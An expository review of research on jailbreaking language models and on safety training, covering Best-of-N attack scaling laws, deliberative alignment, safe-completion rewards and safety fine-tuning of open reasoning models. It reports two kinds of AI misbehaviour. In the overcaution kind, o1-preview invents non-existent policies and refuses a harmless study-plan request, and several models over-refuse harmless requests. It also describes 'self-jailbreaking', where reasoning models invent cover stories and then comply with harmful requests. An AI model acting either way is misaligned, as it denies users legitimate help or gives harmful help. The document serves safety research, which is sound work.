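Dedicated safety training also had mixed results. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. The extra training cut the rewriting attack's success rate from 98% to 75% and the templates' rate only slightly, from 86% to 83%, but GCG's rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this increase to training on attacks written in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's strings. This failure is more serious than the one Howe and colleagues saw when they moved the string to the front, because the model seems to have become more vulnerable to a kind of attack that the training had not covered.

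### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also just keep trying. In *Best-of-N* jailbreaking, a program makes many small random changes to a request and sends every version. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that success after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

−log(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b)

If it holds, a developer could test a model with relatively few attempts and predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve.

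Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the pattern by differences between requests. Each request has its own chance θ of success per attempt, and the requests that hold out longest are those with a very small θ. If the values of θ follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, the share of requests that still resist after N attempts is approximately

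c × N^(−α)

Here c is a constant, and α depends on how many requests have a θ close to zero. A small α means many requests are nearly unbreakable, so extra attempts achieve less. For example, suppose α = 0.4 and 50% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts. Ten times as many attempts would multiply that share by 10^(−0.4), leaving about 20%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which measures each request's success rate p and applies 1 − (1 − p)^n, was off by 12.04 points because it treats any request that failed 100 times as impossible to break.

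They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text worked less often on the first attempt than strings written by a specially trained model. The random changes had overtaken the strings by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on about 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the strings. A ranking of target models could presumably reverse in the same way, so a comparison between a small and a large model based on one attempt may not hold for an attacker who tries many times.

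More capable models may also lose ground more slowly as the attempts add up. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, modelled the share of requests that still resist after k attempts as roughly

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

This is a power law when μ is zero, and resistance fades slowly. If μ is above zero, even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success on every attempt, so resistance falls exponentially. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B's resistance fell exponentially, while that of a much stronger OpenAI model, called GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, stayed close to the power law. But the two models also had different safety training, which could explain the difference.

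*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and the exponential collapse. With up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, the exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred, so a power law fitted to the early attempts would overstate how many requests the model keeps refusing. Biroli attributes the apparent collapse to the limited number of test requests. Once the model has complied with every other request, the curve describes only the hardest one. If each attempt on that request succeeds with probability p, its chance of surviving N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which always falls exponentially.

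Biroli's alternative gives each request a barrier to a harmful answer. Part of the barrier is fixed and reflects baseline safety, and the rest varies with each random change. On two Qwen2.5 chatbots, it predicted results for up to 10,000 attempts more accurately than the beta distribution did. But the tests covered only models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly used random noise inside the model rather than changes to the text.

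The judge matters even more when there are thousands of attempts, because each one is another chance for it to mark a harmless answer as unsafe. In a blind check, people found that only 14% of the answers one of Biroli's two judges had marked as unsafe were harmful, compared with 79% for the other. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar problem with requests that were repeated unchanged. The success rate appeared to be 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers and about 42% when people reviewed them informally.

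Attackers who adapt may also gain less and less from extra effort. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compared four kinds of attack and found that success rose with compute and then levelled off. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found the same pattern in Anthropic's recent models. In one automated search, 247 of the 477 successful attacks on Claude Fable 5 worked at the first step, and by the third step there were few new successes. Wallace and colleagues found with an OpenAI model that attackers who learn from each reply still get more from the same number of queries than those who make independent attempts. A plateau may therefore reflect the limits of a particular attacker as much as the strength of the target model.

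Biroli also measured what training adds to a model of fixed size. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no chatbot training, gave an answer judged unsafe in about half of the attempts with a typical variant of a request. The fixed part of the barrier was 3.8 times as high in the chatbot version. The 7B chatbot also had higher barriers than the 3B one, as expected if size helps after safety training. But Biroli adjusted the noise separately for each model to keep success rates in a similar range, so the two sizes did not face the same attack.

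## How is a model trained to reason about safety rules, and what did that achieve?

Adversarial training teaches a model by example, and Howe and colleagues' classifiers generalised only slightly beyond the attacks in their training. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, instead teaches a model the safety rules themselves. Melody Guan and colleagues developed it for OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, which began with o1.

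According to the introduction to their paper, which the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3* reprints in English, many jailbreaks happen because ordinary models have to infer rules from labelled examples and have to answer at once, with a fixed amount of computation however difficult the case. Deliberative alignment addresses both problems, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

### From written rules to training data

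The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained only to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model requests sorted into safety categories, along with the part of the safety specification that covers each category. The model writes a thinking trace and an answer with these rules in view.
3. A judge model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
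4. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, traces and answers.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on more requests. The judge can still see the rules, and its scores determine the reward.

Removing the rules in step 4 forces the model to learn them. In step 2, the model produces a trace t and an answer a with probability

P(t, a | rules, request)

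and in step 4, training adjusts the model's parameters to increase

log P(t, a | request)

The prompt no longer contains the rules, but the traces still refer to them, so the model has to recall the rules to reproduce the traces. This technique is called context distillation because it moves behaviour that used to depend on the prompt into the model's parameters.

People write the specification and evaluate the finished model, but nobody has to write example traces or answers. Guan and colleagues consider this important because fewer people are qualified to label a model's answers as it becomes more capable. But OpenAI uses the same judge twice. If the judge misapplies a rule, it will keep the wrong examples in step 3 and reward the same mistake in step 5.

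Earlier methods also used written rules, but only to produce labels. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares answers against a list of principles, and its judgments become training data. According to OpenAI, the model being trained is never given the principles themselves. It might learn that one answer about lock-picking is worse than another, but it can't determine from the label whether the problem was the topic, the amount of detail or the user's stated purpose. It can learn this from a reasoning trace that cites the relevant rule.

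### A disguised request

OpenAI published an o1 trace that shows what the training is meant to produce. The user asked, in a simple cipher, how a pornographic website could take payments that the police couldn't trace. Around the cipher, the user added instructions to answer in plain text and not to print the decoded message.

After decoding the request, o1 wrote that running such a website might be legal, but that the user's wish to avoid law enforcement was a problem. It then recalled a rule against advice that helps people do wrong. It concluded that following the instructions around the cipher would mean giving such advice, and it refused in one sentence.

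The request combined the two weaknesses that Wei and colleagues had described. The cipher made it unlike the inputs that safety training usually covers, and the formatting instructions made obedience conflict with safety. o1 decoded the message first, which turned it into an ordinary request that its rules covered. A model that answers immediately has no such step. But OpenAI selected this example, and a single trace can't show how often the approach works.

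### The results for o1

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) compares o1 and two related models with GPT-4o, which does not write a thinking trace. Another model graded the answers. The table converts the published scores into failure rates, so lower is better.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, standard set | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Unsafe answers, challenging set | 28.7% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 8% |
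| Unsafe answers, toxic conversations from WildChat | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 2% |
| Harmless requests refused, standard set | 9% | 7% | 10% | 7% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 7.6% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 6% |

The standard set was too easy to show a difference between the models. On the challenging set, o1 gave less than a third as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o. This improvement didn't come from a general tendency to refuse more, because o1 also refused slightly fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

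The trade-off was different for requests that combined text and images. GPT-4o refused 52% of the harmless ones and o1 refused only 4%, but o1 had a higher rate of unsafe answers, at 4% compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Most users would probably still consider o1 an improvement.

OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with attacks found in real ChatGPT conversations, publicly known attacks applied to its standard harmful requests, attacks by human red-teamers, and the academic benchmark StrongREJECT. On StrongREJECT it reported goodness@0.1, a strict measure of a model's safety against the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques for each request. If a model refuses a request under 18 of 20 techniques and fully complies under the other two, its average safety is 90%, but its goodness@0.1 is zero.

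The o1 models did better than GPT-4o on these jailbreak tests, with the largest gain on StrongREJECT. OpenAI also compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that o1 combined jailbreak resistance on StrongREJECT with low over-refusal on XSTest better than any of the other models.

StrongREJECT uses common attacks from the research literature, so the result shows that o1 resisted attacks developed for earlier models. Attackers who know that a model reasons over rules can design requests to mislead that reasoning, which nobody had a reason to do before such models existed. Panfilov and colleagues' results also suggest that a more capable attacker would have found more weaknesses.

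### What each stage adds, and how far it generalises

Guan and colleagues ran ablation studies, removing parts of the method to see what each contributes. They concluded that fine-tuning on the traces gives the model a strong starting point for reasoning about safety, and that reinforcement learning then refines it.

*PolicyAlign* (2026), a study of training from written policies, reports results for a similar comparison, testing three models after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning with a policy. The harmful response rate is an average over four benchmarks, two of which consist of jailbreaks.

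| Model | Harmful responses, fine-tuning | Harmful responses, reinforcement learning | XSTest score, fine-tuning | XSTest score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.62% | 5.61% | 73.2 | 79.4 |
| Second model | 8.03% | 7.50% | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Third model | 3.65% | 3.49% | 80.0 | 86.2 |

A higher XSTest score means less over-refusal. Reinforcement learning barely changed how often the models gave harmful help, and two of the three models did slightly worse after it on one of the jailbreak benchmarks. It mainly helped the models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. This fits Guan and colleagues' description of reinforcement learning as a refinement, although the models were different and OpenAI used far more computation.

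OpenAI also reports that deliberative alignment generalises well to safety situations unlike those in the training data. If the model has learned a rule rather than a set of phrases, it should apply that rule equally well to a request in Polish or in code.

Whether safety reasoning carries over to other languages may depend on the model and the amount of training. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a small experiment on a multilingual reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment adapted STAR-1, a safety training set of about 1,000 examples with reasoning based on written policies. Translating only the requests did not make the model safe across languages, but translating the reasoning as well did. The model's safety reasoning seems to have been tied to the language of its training. This might not happen in a larger model with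 more training, but the experiment didn't test one.

### Did the rules make the difference?

OpenAI's comparison can't show how much of o1's improvement came from deliberative alignment. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning to reason, which would have made it better at decoding disguised requests even without new safety training. Its pretraining data may also have been different, and it kept the refusal training OpenAI had developed for earlier models.

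OpenAI had also taught o1 an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the company's instructions above developers' instructions, and developers' above users'. It did this by training the model on examples of conflicting instructions to follow the higher-ranking one. In one test, a system message told the model to act as a maths tutor and not reveal an answer, and the user then tried to trick it into revealing the answer. GPT-4o kept to its instructions 33% of the time and o1 95%. Many jailbreaks work by getting the model to put the user's instructions first, so this training could account for some of o1's resistance.

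The smaller o1-mini has far less factual knowledge than o1 or GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered 7% correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o and 47% for o1. Yet it did about as well as o1 on the challenging refusal set and much better than GPT-4o, so broad factual knowledge can't be what made the o1 models safer. Both o1 models were trained to reason and trained on safety rules, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

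A cleaner test would train two copies of the same reasoning model, one with ordinary refusal training and the other with deliberative alignment. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* comes closer to this. It found that models trained directly to refuse relied on superficial shortcuts, which failed on unfamiliar attacks. Training the models to reason about each request using written guidelines substantially improved their resistance to such attacks. This supports OpenAI's explanation, because the benefit appeared without the other differences between GPT-4o and o1.

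Memorizing rules also introduces a new error, in which the model recalls a rule that doesn't exist. OpenAI found examples while checking o1-preview's thinking traces for signs of deception. In one, a user asked for a study plan for a university application. The model reasoned that writing it would be cheating, decided that this was forbidden, and refused. OpenAI's monitor flagged 180 of 102,443 responses, and 91 of those involved an invented policy.

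That is about one response in 1,100, but the number is rough. The monitor was a GPT-4o model that looked for deception, so it could have missed invented rules that led to an openly explained refusal. OpenAI also measured the monitor's 92% accuracy on only a small set of examples. Including the rules in every prompt would make invented rules less likely, but it would also make the input much longer.

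### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI continued to use deliberative alignment after o1. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* documents its use in o3-mini, and Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe it as the safety training method for o1 and o3. GPT-5's safety training builds on deliberative alignment but teaches the model what a safe answer may contain, rather than when to refuse, as o3's training did.

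Yuan and colleagues show why with two versions of a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, both asking for the same information. When the question read like an engineering exercise, o3 answered it in full. When the opening was a little blunter, o3 recalled its rule on weapons and refused. The model had learned the rule but applied it according to the request's apparent purpose, which an attacker can easily disguise.

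Their alternative, safe-completion training, keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment almost unchanged. The model still learns from traces written with access to the rules, but it chooses between three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives.

The larger change is in reinforcement learning. Two judges read the request and the final answer. One scores safety, s, from 0 for a serious violation to 1 for full compliance with the rules, and the other scores helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

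r = h × s

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets little because it is safe but unhelpful. A refusal with useful alternatives can get much more, since the helpfulness score also covers indirect help. For example, if both answers have a safety score of s = 1, a bare refusal with a helpfulness score of h = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.1, while a general answer with h = 0.6 gets 0.6.

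This formula can still reward a mild violation more than a safe answer. In the same example, a fuller answer with h = 1 would earn more than the safe one if its safety score were above 0.6. The training therefore discourages severe failures much more strongly than borderline ones, and the model's strictness depends on how harshly the judge scores small violations.

OpenAI also rewrote its rules on illicit behaviour to suit the new aim. They are now based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than on whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing. A general description of how car thieves work is allowed, but step-by-step guidance isn't. The model still refuses a user who openly states a harmful intention, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

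### How the two kinds of training compare

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training more carefully than OpenAI had compared o1 with GPT-4o. They trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions, with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, although those two differ in many other ways.

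The tests used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. In the controlled pair, safe completion made answers to ambiguous requests safer and barely changed safety on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

Human reviewers then judged 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour. They didn't see OpenAI's rules or know which model had written which answer.

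| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four ratings, fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Yuan and colleagues still treat the two models in the controlled pair as about equally safe.

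The remaining failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Attack success rates usually count a vague answer and a detailed one as the same failure, so two models could have equal rates even if one gives attackers far less usable help.

The controlled model with safe-completion training was slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse in only one category, malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor ones, which a reward that tolerates borderline answers would tend to produce.

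On malicious requests, the model trained on safe completion gained more than a point in helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal gets the lowest score by definition, so a model that adds an explanation or an alternative scores higher even if it is no better at recognising an attack.

These tests mainly concern requests with an unclear purpose, and the prompts came from ordinary use rather than a jailbreak benchmark. Safe completion should help against cover stories, because a false purpose doesn't change what the answer contains. The tests give less reason to expect protection from optimised strings or long persuasive conversations.

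Yuan and colleagues also suggest that safe completion suits stronger models especially well, because the gains were larger from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking than in the controlled pair. But the comparison did not include a version of GPT-5 trained only to refuse, so the effect of safe completion can't be separated from that of OpenAI's other changes. The larger gains are therefore not direct evidence that capability makes safety training more effective.

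### Rules, cases and reasons

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The company is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

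This could make refusals more robust, because a reason extends to cases that a rule doesn't cover. If a model has learned that a rule exists to keep people from making explosives, it can recognise a new way to make them. But an attacker can also argue against the reason, for instance by claiming that the danger doesn't exist in this case.

There are no results from the new approach yet. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Reuters story, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the updated document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the updated document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticises many of its new examples for teaching a model little about difficult cases, because several considerations already point to the same answer.

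Examples of how to apply safety rules may matter more than the rules, at least for weaker models. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested deliberative alignment on open models, which they describe as typically lacking advanced reasoning. They compared detailed written rules with illustrative cases. Citing the detailed rules reduced harmful answers inconsistently and regularly made the models less helpful.

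Jin and colleagues' method, CADA, uses reinforcement learning to train a model on reasoning it generates itself, guided by illustrative cases. They report that it improved safety on StrongREJECT and two other sets of harmful requests, reduced over-refusal on XSTest, and preserved performance on general tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. They conclude that varied cases generalise better than a fixed list of rules.

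Differences in capability could explain part of the contrast with o1. To apply a long rulebook, a model has to find the relevant passage, interpret it and weigh exceptions, and a weak reasoner may instead learn to refuse whenever a rule might apply. A case shows the outcome directly, so it requires less interpretation. If this explanation is right, detailed rules should become more useful as models reason better, and the advantage of cases should shrink. Jin and colleagues' finding that detailed rules made models less helpful fits this explanation, but they compared rules with cases, not rules with and without the reasons behind them.

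## What happens when reasoning comes without safety training, and can the training be added later?

OpenAI trained o1 both to reason and to apply safety rules, so its results can't show what reasoning does on its own. Open reasoning models give a better indication because several developers released theirs with little safety training.

The best known is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It performed about as well as o1 on mathematics, coding and science, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that it had no extensive safety training. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with V3, DeepSeek's model without long thinking traces. It also tested a distilled model, a 70B Llama chatbot that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's output. The first four columns give the share of harmful requests that each model handled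 safely, and the last gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that it refused fully or partly.

| Model | Broad policy test | Cyberattacks | Running harmful code | Phishing | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 38.8% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| R1 | 51.6% | 7.4% | 49.6% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9% | 27.1% | 70.4% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 70B distilled from R1 | 46.0% | 22.3% | 43.2% | 0% | 5.2% |
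| o3-mini | 70.1% | 80.9% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 7.2% |

R1 was safer than V3 on the broad test but less safe on two of the three cybersecurity tests, so reasoning had no consistent effect on safety. The distilled Llama was less safe than the original Llama on all four tests. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained with deliberative alignment, was by far the safest and refused harmless requests only slightly more often. R1's harmful answers were more useful to an attacker than V3's. Its phishing attempts scored 2.89 out of 5 for persuasion and related skills, compared with 2.17 for V3's.

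Other tests found the same gap, though the rates vary widely with the requests and the judge. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, found that the 70B version of R1 gave unsafe answers in 12% of cases and o3-mini in 1.2%. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful requests. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), says the model relies heavily on an external filter, called a risk control system, and advises developers who use open models to add a similar one.

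DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 still had the problem. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gave it a harmful-help score of 30.0% on 120 plain requests and 39.6% with jailbreaks, compared with 5.8% and 0.0% for OpenAI's o3. Newer open models may have had more safety training, so these figures describe only the open models of 2025.

Results were similar for smaller models. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five open o1-style models. Four of them, all based on 8B Llama models, refused 26% to 34% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 88% for the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B chatbot. The fifth, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, refused 88.5%.

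Jailbreaks nearly erased the ordinary chatbot's safety advantage over the four Llama-based reasoning models. The reasoning models averaged between 0.33 and 0.49 against two kinds of jailbreak on StrongREJECT's goodness scale, where 1 is fully safe, and the chatbot scored 0.41. Its safety training had taught it to refuse openly harmful requests but added little protection against disguised ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested reasoning without further training by prompting the Llama chatbot to think step by step. Its score on school maths problems rose from 85.6% to 87.1%, but its goodness score under jailbreaks fell slightly, from 0.41 to 0.38, and its refusal rate for requests involving stereotypes fell from 87% to 65%. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed papers up to June 2025, likewise conclude that leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as other models.

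### Refusals lost through harmless training

Reasoning training can also remove refusals that a model already had. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) sent 313 plainly harmful StrongREJECT requests, with no jailbreak, to nine reasoning models and the models they came from. The original models gave harmful help less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models, which had been trained on maths, code or science problems, gave it 60% to 95% of the time. A response counted as harmful help if it contained even one useful detail.

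Some of these comparisons overstate the loss. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) lists the models that DeepSeek's distilled models were trained from, and most were not safety-trained chatbots. The 8B model, for example, was trained from the base version of Llama 3.1, which rarely refused requests. The gap between the 8B model and the Llama chatbot therefore mainly reflects safety training that the 8B model never received.

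The s1.1 models are a clearer case. Their developers took Qwen2.5 chatbots, which already refused harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on about 1,000 science and puzzle problems with the reasoning written out. The resulting 7B model gave harmful help on 80.2% of the requests. The training data contained nothing harmful, and Yong and Bach found none of the phrases models usually use to justify complying, such as "hypothetical" or "maybe the user", in it.

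The models came up with those excuses themselves. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote in its reasoning trace that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It appeared in about 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

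In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking traces, the model also identified the request as harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the same requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Poor understanding therefore did not cause these failures. Mismatched generalisation doesn't explain them well either, because the requests were blunt and in ordinary English.

To see whether the excuses had any effect, Yong and Bach paused s1.1-7B whenever it wrote one and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. They compared the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. After an excuse, a measure of the model's tendency to comply rose by 3.1 on average, and a measure of the request's perceived harmfulness fell by 2.9. After the replacement sentence, both measures barely changed.

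### What a thousand safety examples can do

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a small dataset to supply the missing training. They collected about 41,000 distinct harmful requests and wrote rules for eight categories of harm. Following the first stage of deliberative alignment, they had R1 write the traces and answers, and GPT-4o graded them for safety, relevant use of the rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the researchers selected a varied set of 1,000 from these. R1 had little safety training, but with the rules in its prompt it could produce good safety reasoning at least some of the time.

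The researchers fine-tuned five distilled R1 models on the set. In the table, "all tests" is the average rate of unsafe answers on four benchmarks, one of which, WildJailbreak, consists of jailbreaks. The reasoning score is the average across five tests of maths, coding and knowledge.

| Model | Unsafe, all tests | Unsafe, jailbreaks only | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 64.2% → 9.7% | 46.8% → 15.2% | 44.2 → 43.0 |
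| Qwen 7B | 54.6% → 6.7% | 50.0% → 12.4% | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 44.3% → 5.4% | 46.8% → 7.2% | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 35.5% → 4.4% | 40.0% → 7.2% | 70.2 → 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 31.6% → 3.9% | 41.6% → 6.4% | 74.8 → 76.1 |

This comes close to testing whether safety training works better on larger models. Across all four benchmarks, it apparently doesn't. Larger models started out safer, but the training removed 85% to 88% of unsafe answers at every size. The jailbreak results alone give some evidence that size helps. The models started within ten points of one another, and the training removed about 68% of the failures in the smallest model and 82% to 85% in the three largest. But there were only 250 jailbreaks and one model at each size. The two smallest models also came from a version of Qwen specialised in maths, while the 14B and 32B models came from the general version.

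The training reduced reasoning ability by at most three points, but it made the models refuse many harmless requests. STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, and the 7B and 8B models trained on it refused about 31% of the harmless questions in XSTest. When the researchers added harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, over-refusal fell to about 22%, but the share of safe answers to harmful requests also fell, from 94.0% to 90.3%. Part of the original safety gain therefore probably came from the models refusing more requests of every kind.

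The written rules seem to have mattered more than the amount of data. SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety examples whose reasoning cites no rules, left 29.4% of the 7B model's answers unsafe, more than four times the rate after STAR-1. The reasoning in the examples also mattered, particularly for small models. Training on the final answers alone raised the share of unsafe answers from 9.7% to 45.9% for the 1.5B model and from 5.4% to 10.5% for the 8B Llama. For ordinary chatbots, which answer without a thinking trace, training on answers alone worked slightly better, so safety examples may work best when they match the way a model already responds.

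Even fewer examples can be enough to make a model refuse blunt requests. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen chatbot, this time mixing 50 of the STAR-1 examples into the science problems. The share of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on tests of maths and science. Their safety tests didn't include harmless requests, so we don't know how often the retrained model refuses those too. In about 37% of its safe answers, the trace still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway.

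Three common types of jailbreak still succeeded against the retrained model 14% to 17% of the time, and WildJailbreak's prompts succeeded 19.7% of the time. Yong and Bach also trained a Llama model in the same way. WildJailbreak's prompts succeeded against it 24.6% of the time after training on 50 examples and 21.4% after training on the full 1,000. Because twenty times as much data of the same kind made little difference, they concluded that safety training also needs examples of attacks.

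### An attempt to reproduce deliberative alignment

Zhang and colleagues tried to copy OpenAI's method on two of the 8B reasoning models. They used OpenAI's o1-preview to draft safety policies, which they organised by hand. The models used these policies to reason through 25,000 safety-related requests, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the responses that ended in a refusal. The table gives goodness scores and, in the last column, accuracy on school maths problems.

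| Model | No jailbreak | Automated rewriting | Misleading framing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenO1, before | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 87.4% |
| OpenO1, after | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 86.6% |
| Distilled R1, before | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 91.3% |
| Distilled R1, after | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 91.1% |
| Llama 3.1 chatbot with STAIR | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 87.6% |

Both models became much better at refusing blunt requests and barely worse at maths, but remained easy to jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models reasoned too poorly, that the training data contained too few complex cases, or that the method needed the reinforcement learning they had left out. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also didn't test for over-refusal, which a model trained only on refusals could easily learn.

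Their own method, STAIR, did better against jailbreaks. It starts from an ordinary safety-trained chatbot and first teaches it to reason in labelled steps. The model then explores many possible next steps for each request and rates the answers they lead to. Each answer gets a helpfulness score H and a safety score S, both between −1 and 1, and a combined reward of

R = S × H + 2S

The reward is R = S × (H + 2), where S is the safety score and H is the helpfulness score. Because H + 2 is always at least 1, any safe answer gets a positive reward and any unsafe answer a negative one. Helpfulness raises the reward for a safe answer and lowers it for an unsafe one. With S = −1, a detailed unsafe answer (H = 1) scores −3 and a useless one (H = −1) scores −1. OpenAI's safe-completion reward, h × s, gives both of these answers zero. The researchers trained the model to prefer the better steps and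 repeated the process three times.

STAIR and the reproduction drew their requests from the same pool, which included 3,000 jailbreaks, so a lack of jailbreak examples alone probably doesn't explain the reproduction's weakness. More likely explanations are that STAIR started with a safety-trained model and repeatedly trained it on preferences between steps. STAIR raised the Llama chatbot's maths score from 85.6% to 87.6% and improved its results on a general helpfulness test, but the study didn't measure how many harmless requests the trained chatbot refused on XSTest.

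### When the teacher and the student are different models

OpenAI's models learned from safety reasoning they had generated themselves. Developers of small models often use a stronger model as the teacher instead. Pathmanathan and Huang tested whether a better teacher produces a safer student, using seven reasoning models from 1.5B to 70B parameters as teachers and six chatbots from 0.5B to 14B as students.

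Each teacher wrote policy-based traces and answers for the 41,000 requests in STAR-1's larger pool. Meta's Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, filtered out the harmful responses, and the students learned to imitate the rest. Larger teachers produced fewer harmful responses before filtering, but their students weren't reliably safer. The table shows attack success rates for two of the students on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts.

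| Teacher | Llama 1B, attack success | Qwen 14B, attack success | Qwen 14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 18.7% | 35.4% | not reported |
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | 20.0% | 22.2% | 44.2% |
| Distilled R1, 7B | 21.4% | 17.8% | 68.4% |
| Distilled R1, 8B | 11.0% | 9.8% | 77.4% |
| Distilled R1, 14B | 44.1% | 15.4% | 84.3% |
| Distilled R1, 32B | 25.6% | 21.0% | 87.1% |
| Distilled R1, 70B | 47.3% | 19.3% | 84.1% |
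| QwQ-32B | 20.4% | 54.2% | 67.8% |

The 8B Llama teacher protected both students best. The 70B teacher made the small Llama student more than twice as easy to jailbreak as it had been before any of this training. The 14B student lost much of its general ability when it learned from the weak 1.5B teacher. Reinforcement learning after the imitation stage did not eliminate the differences between teachers.

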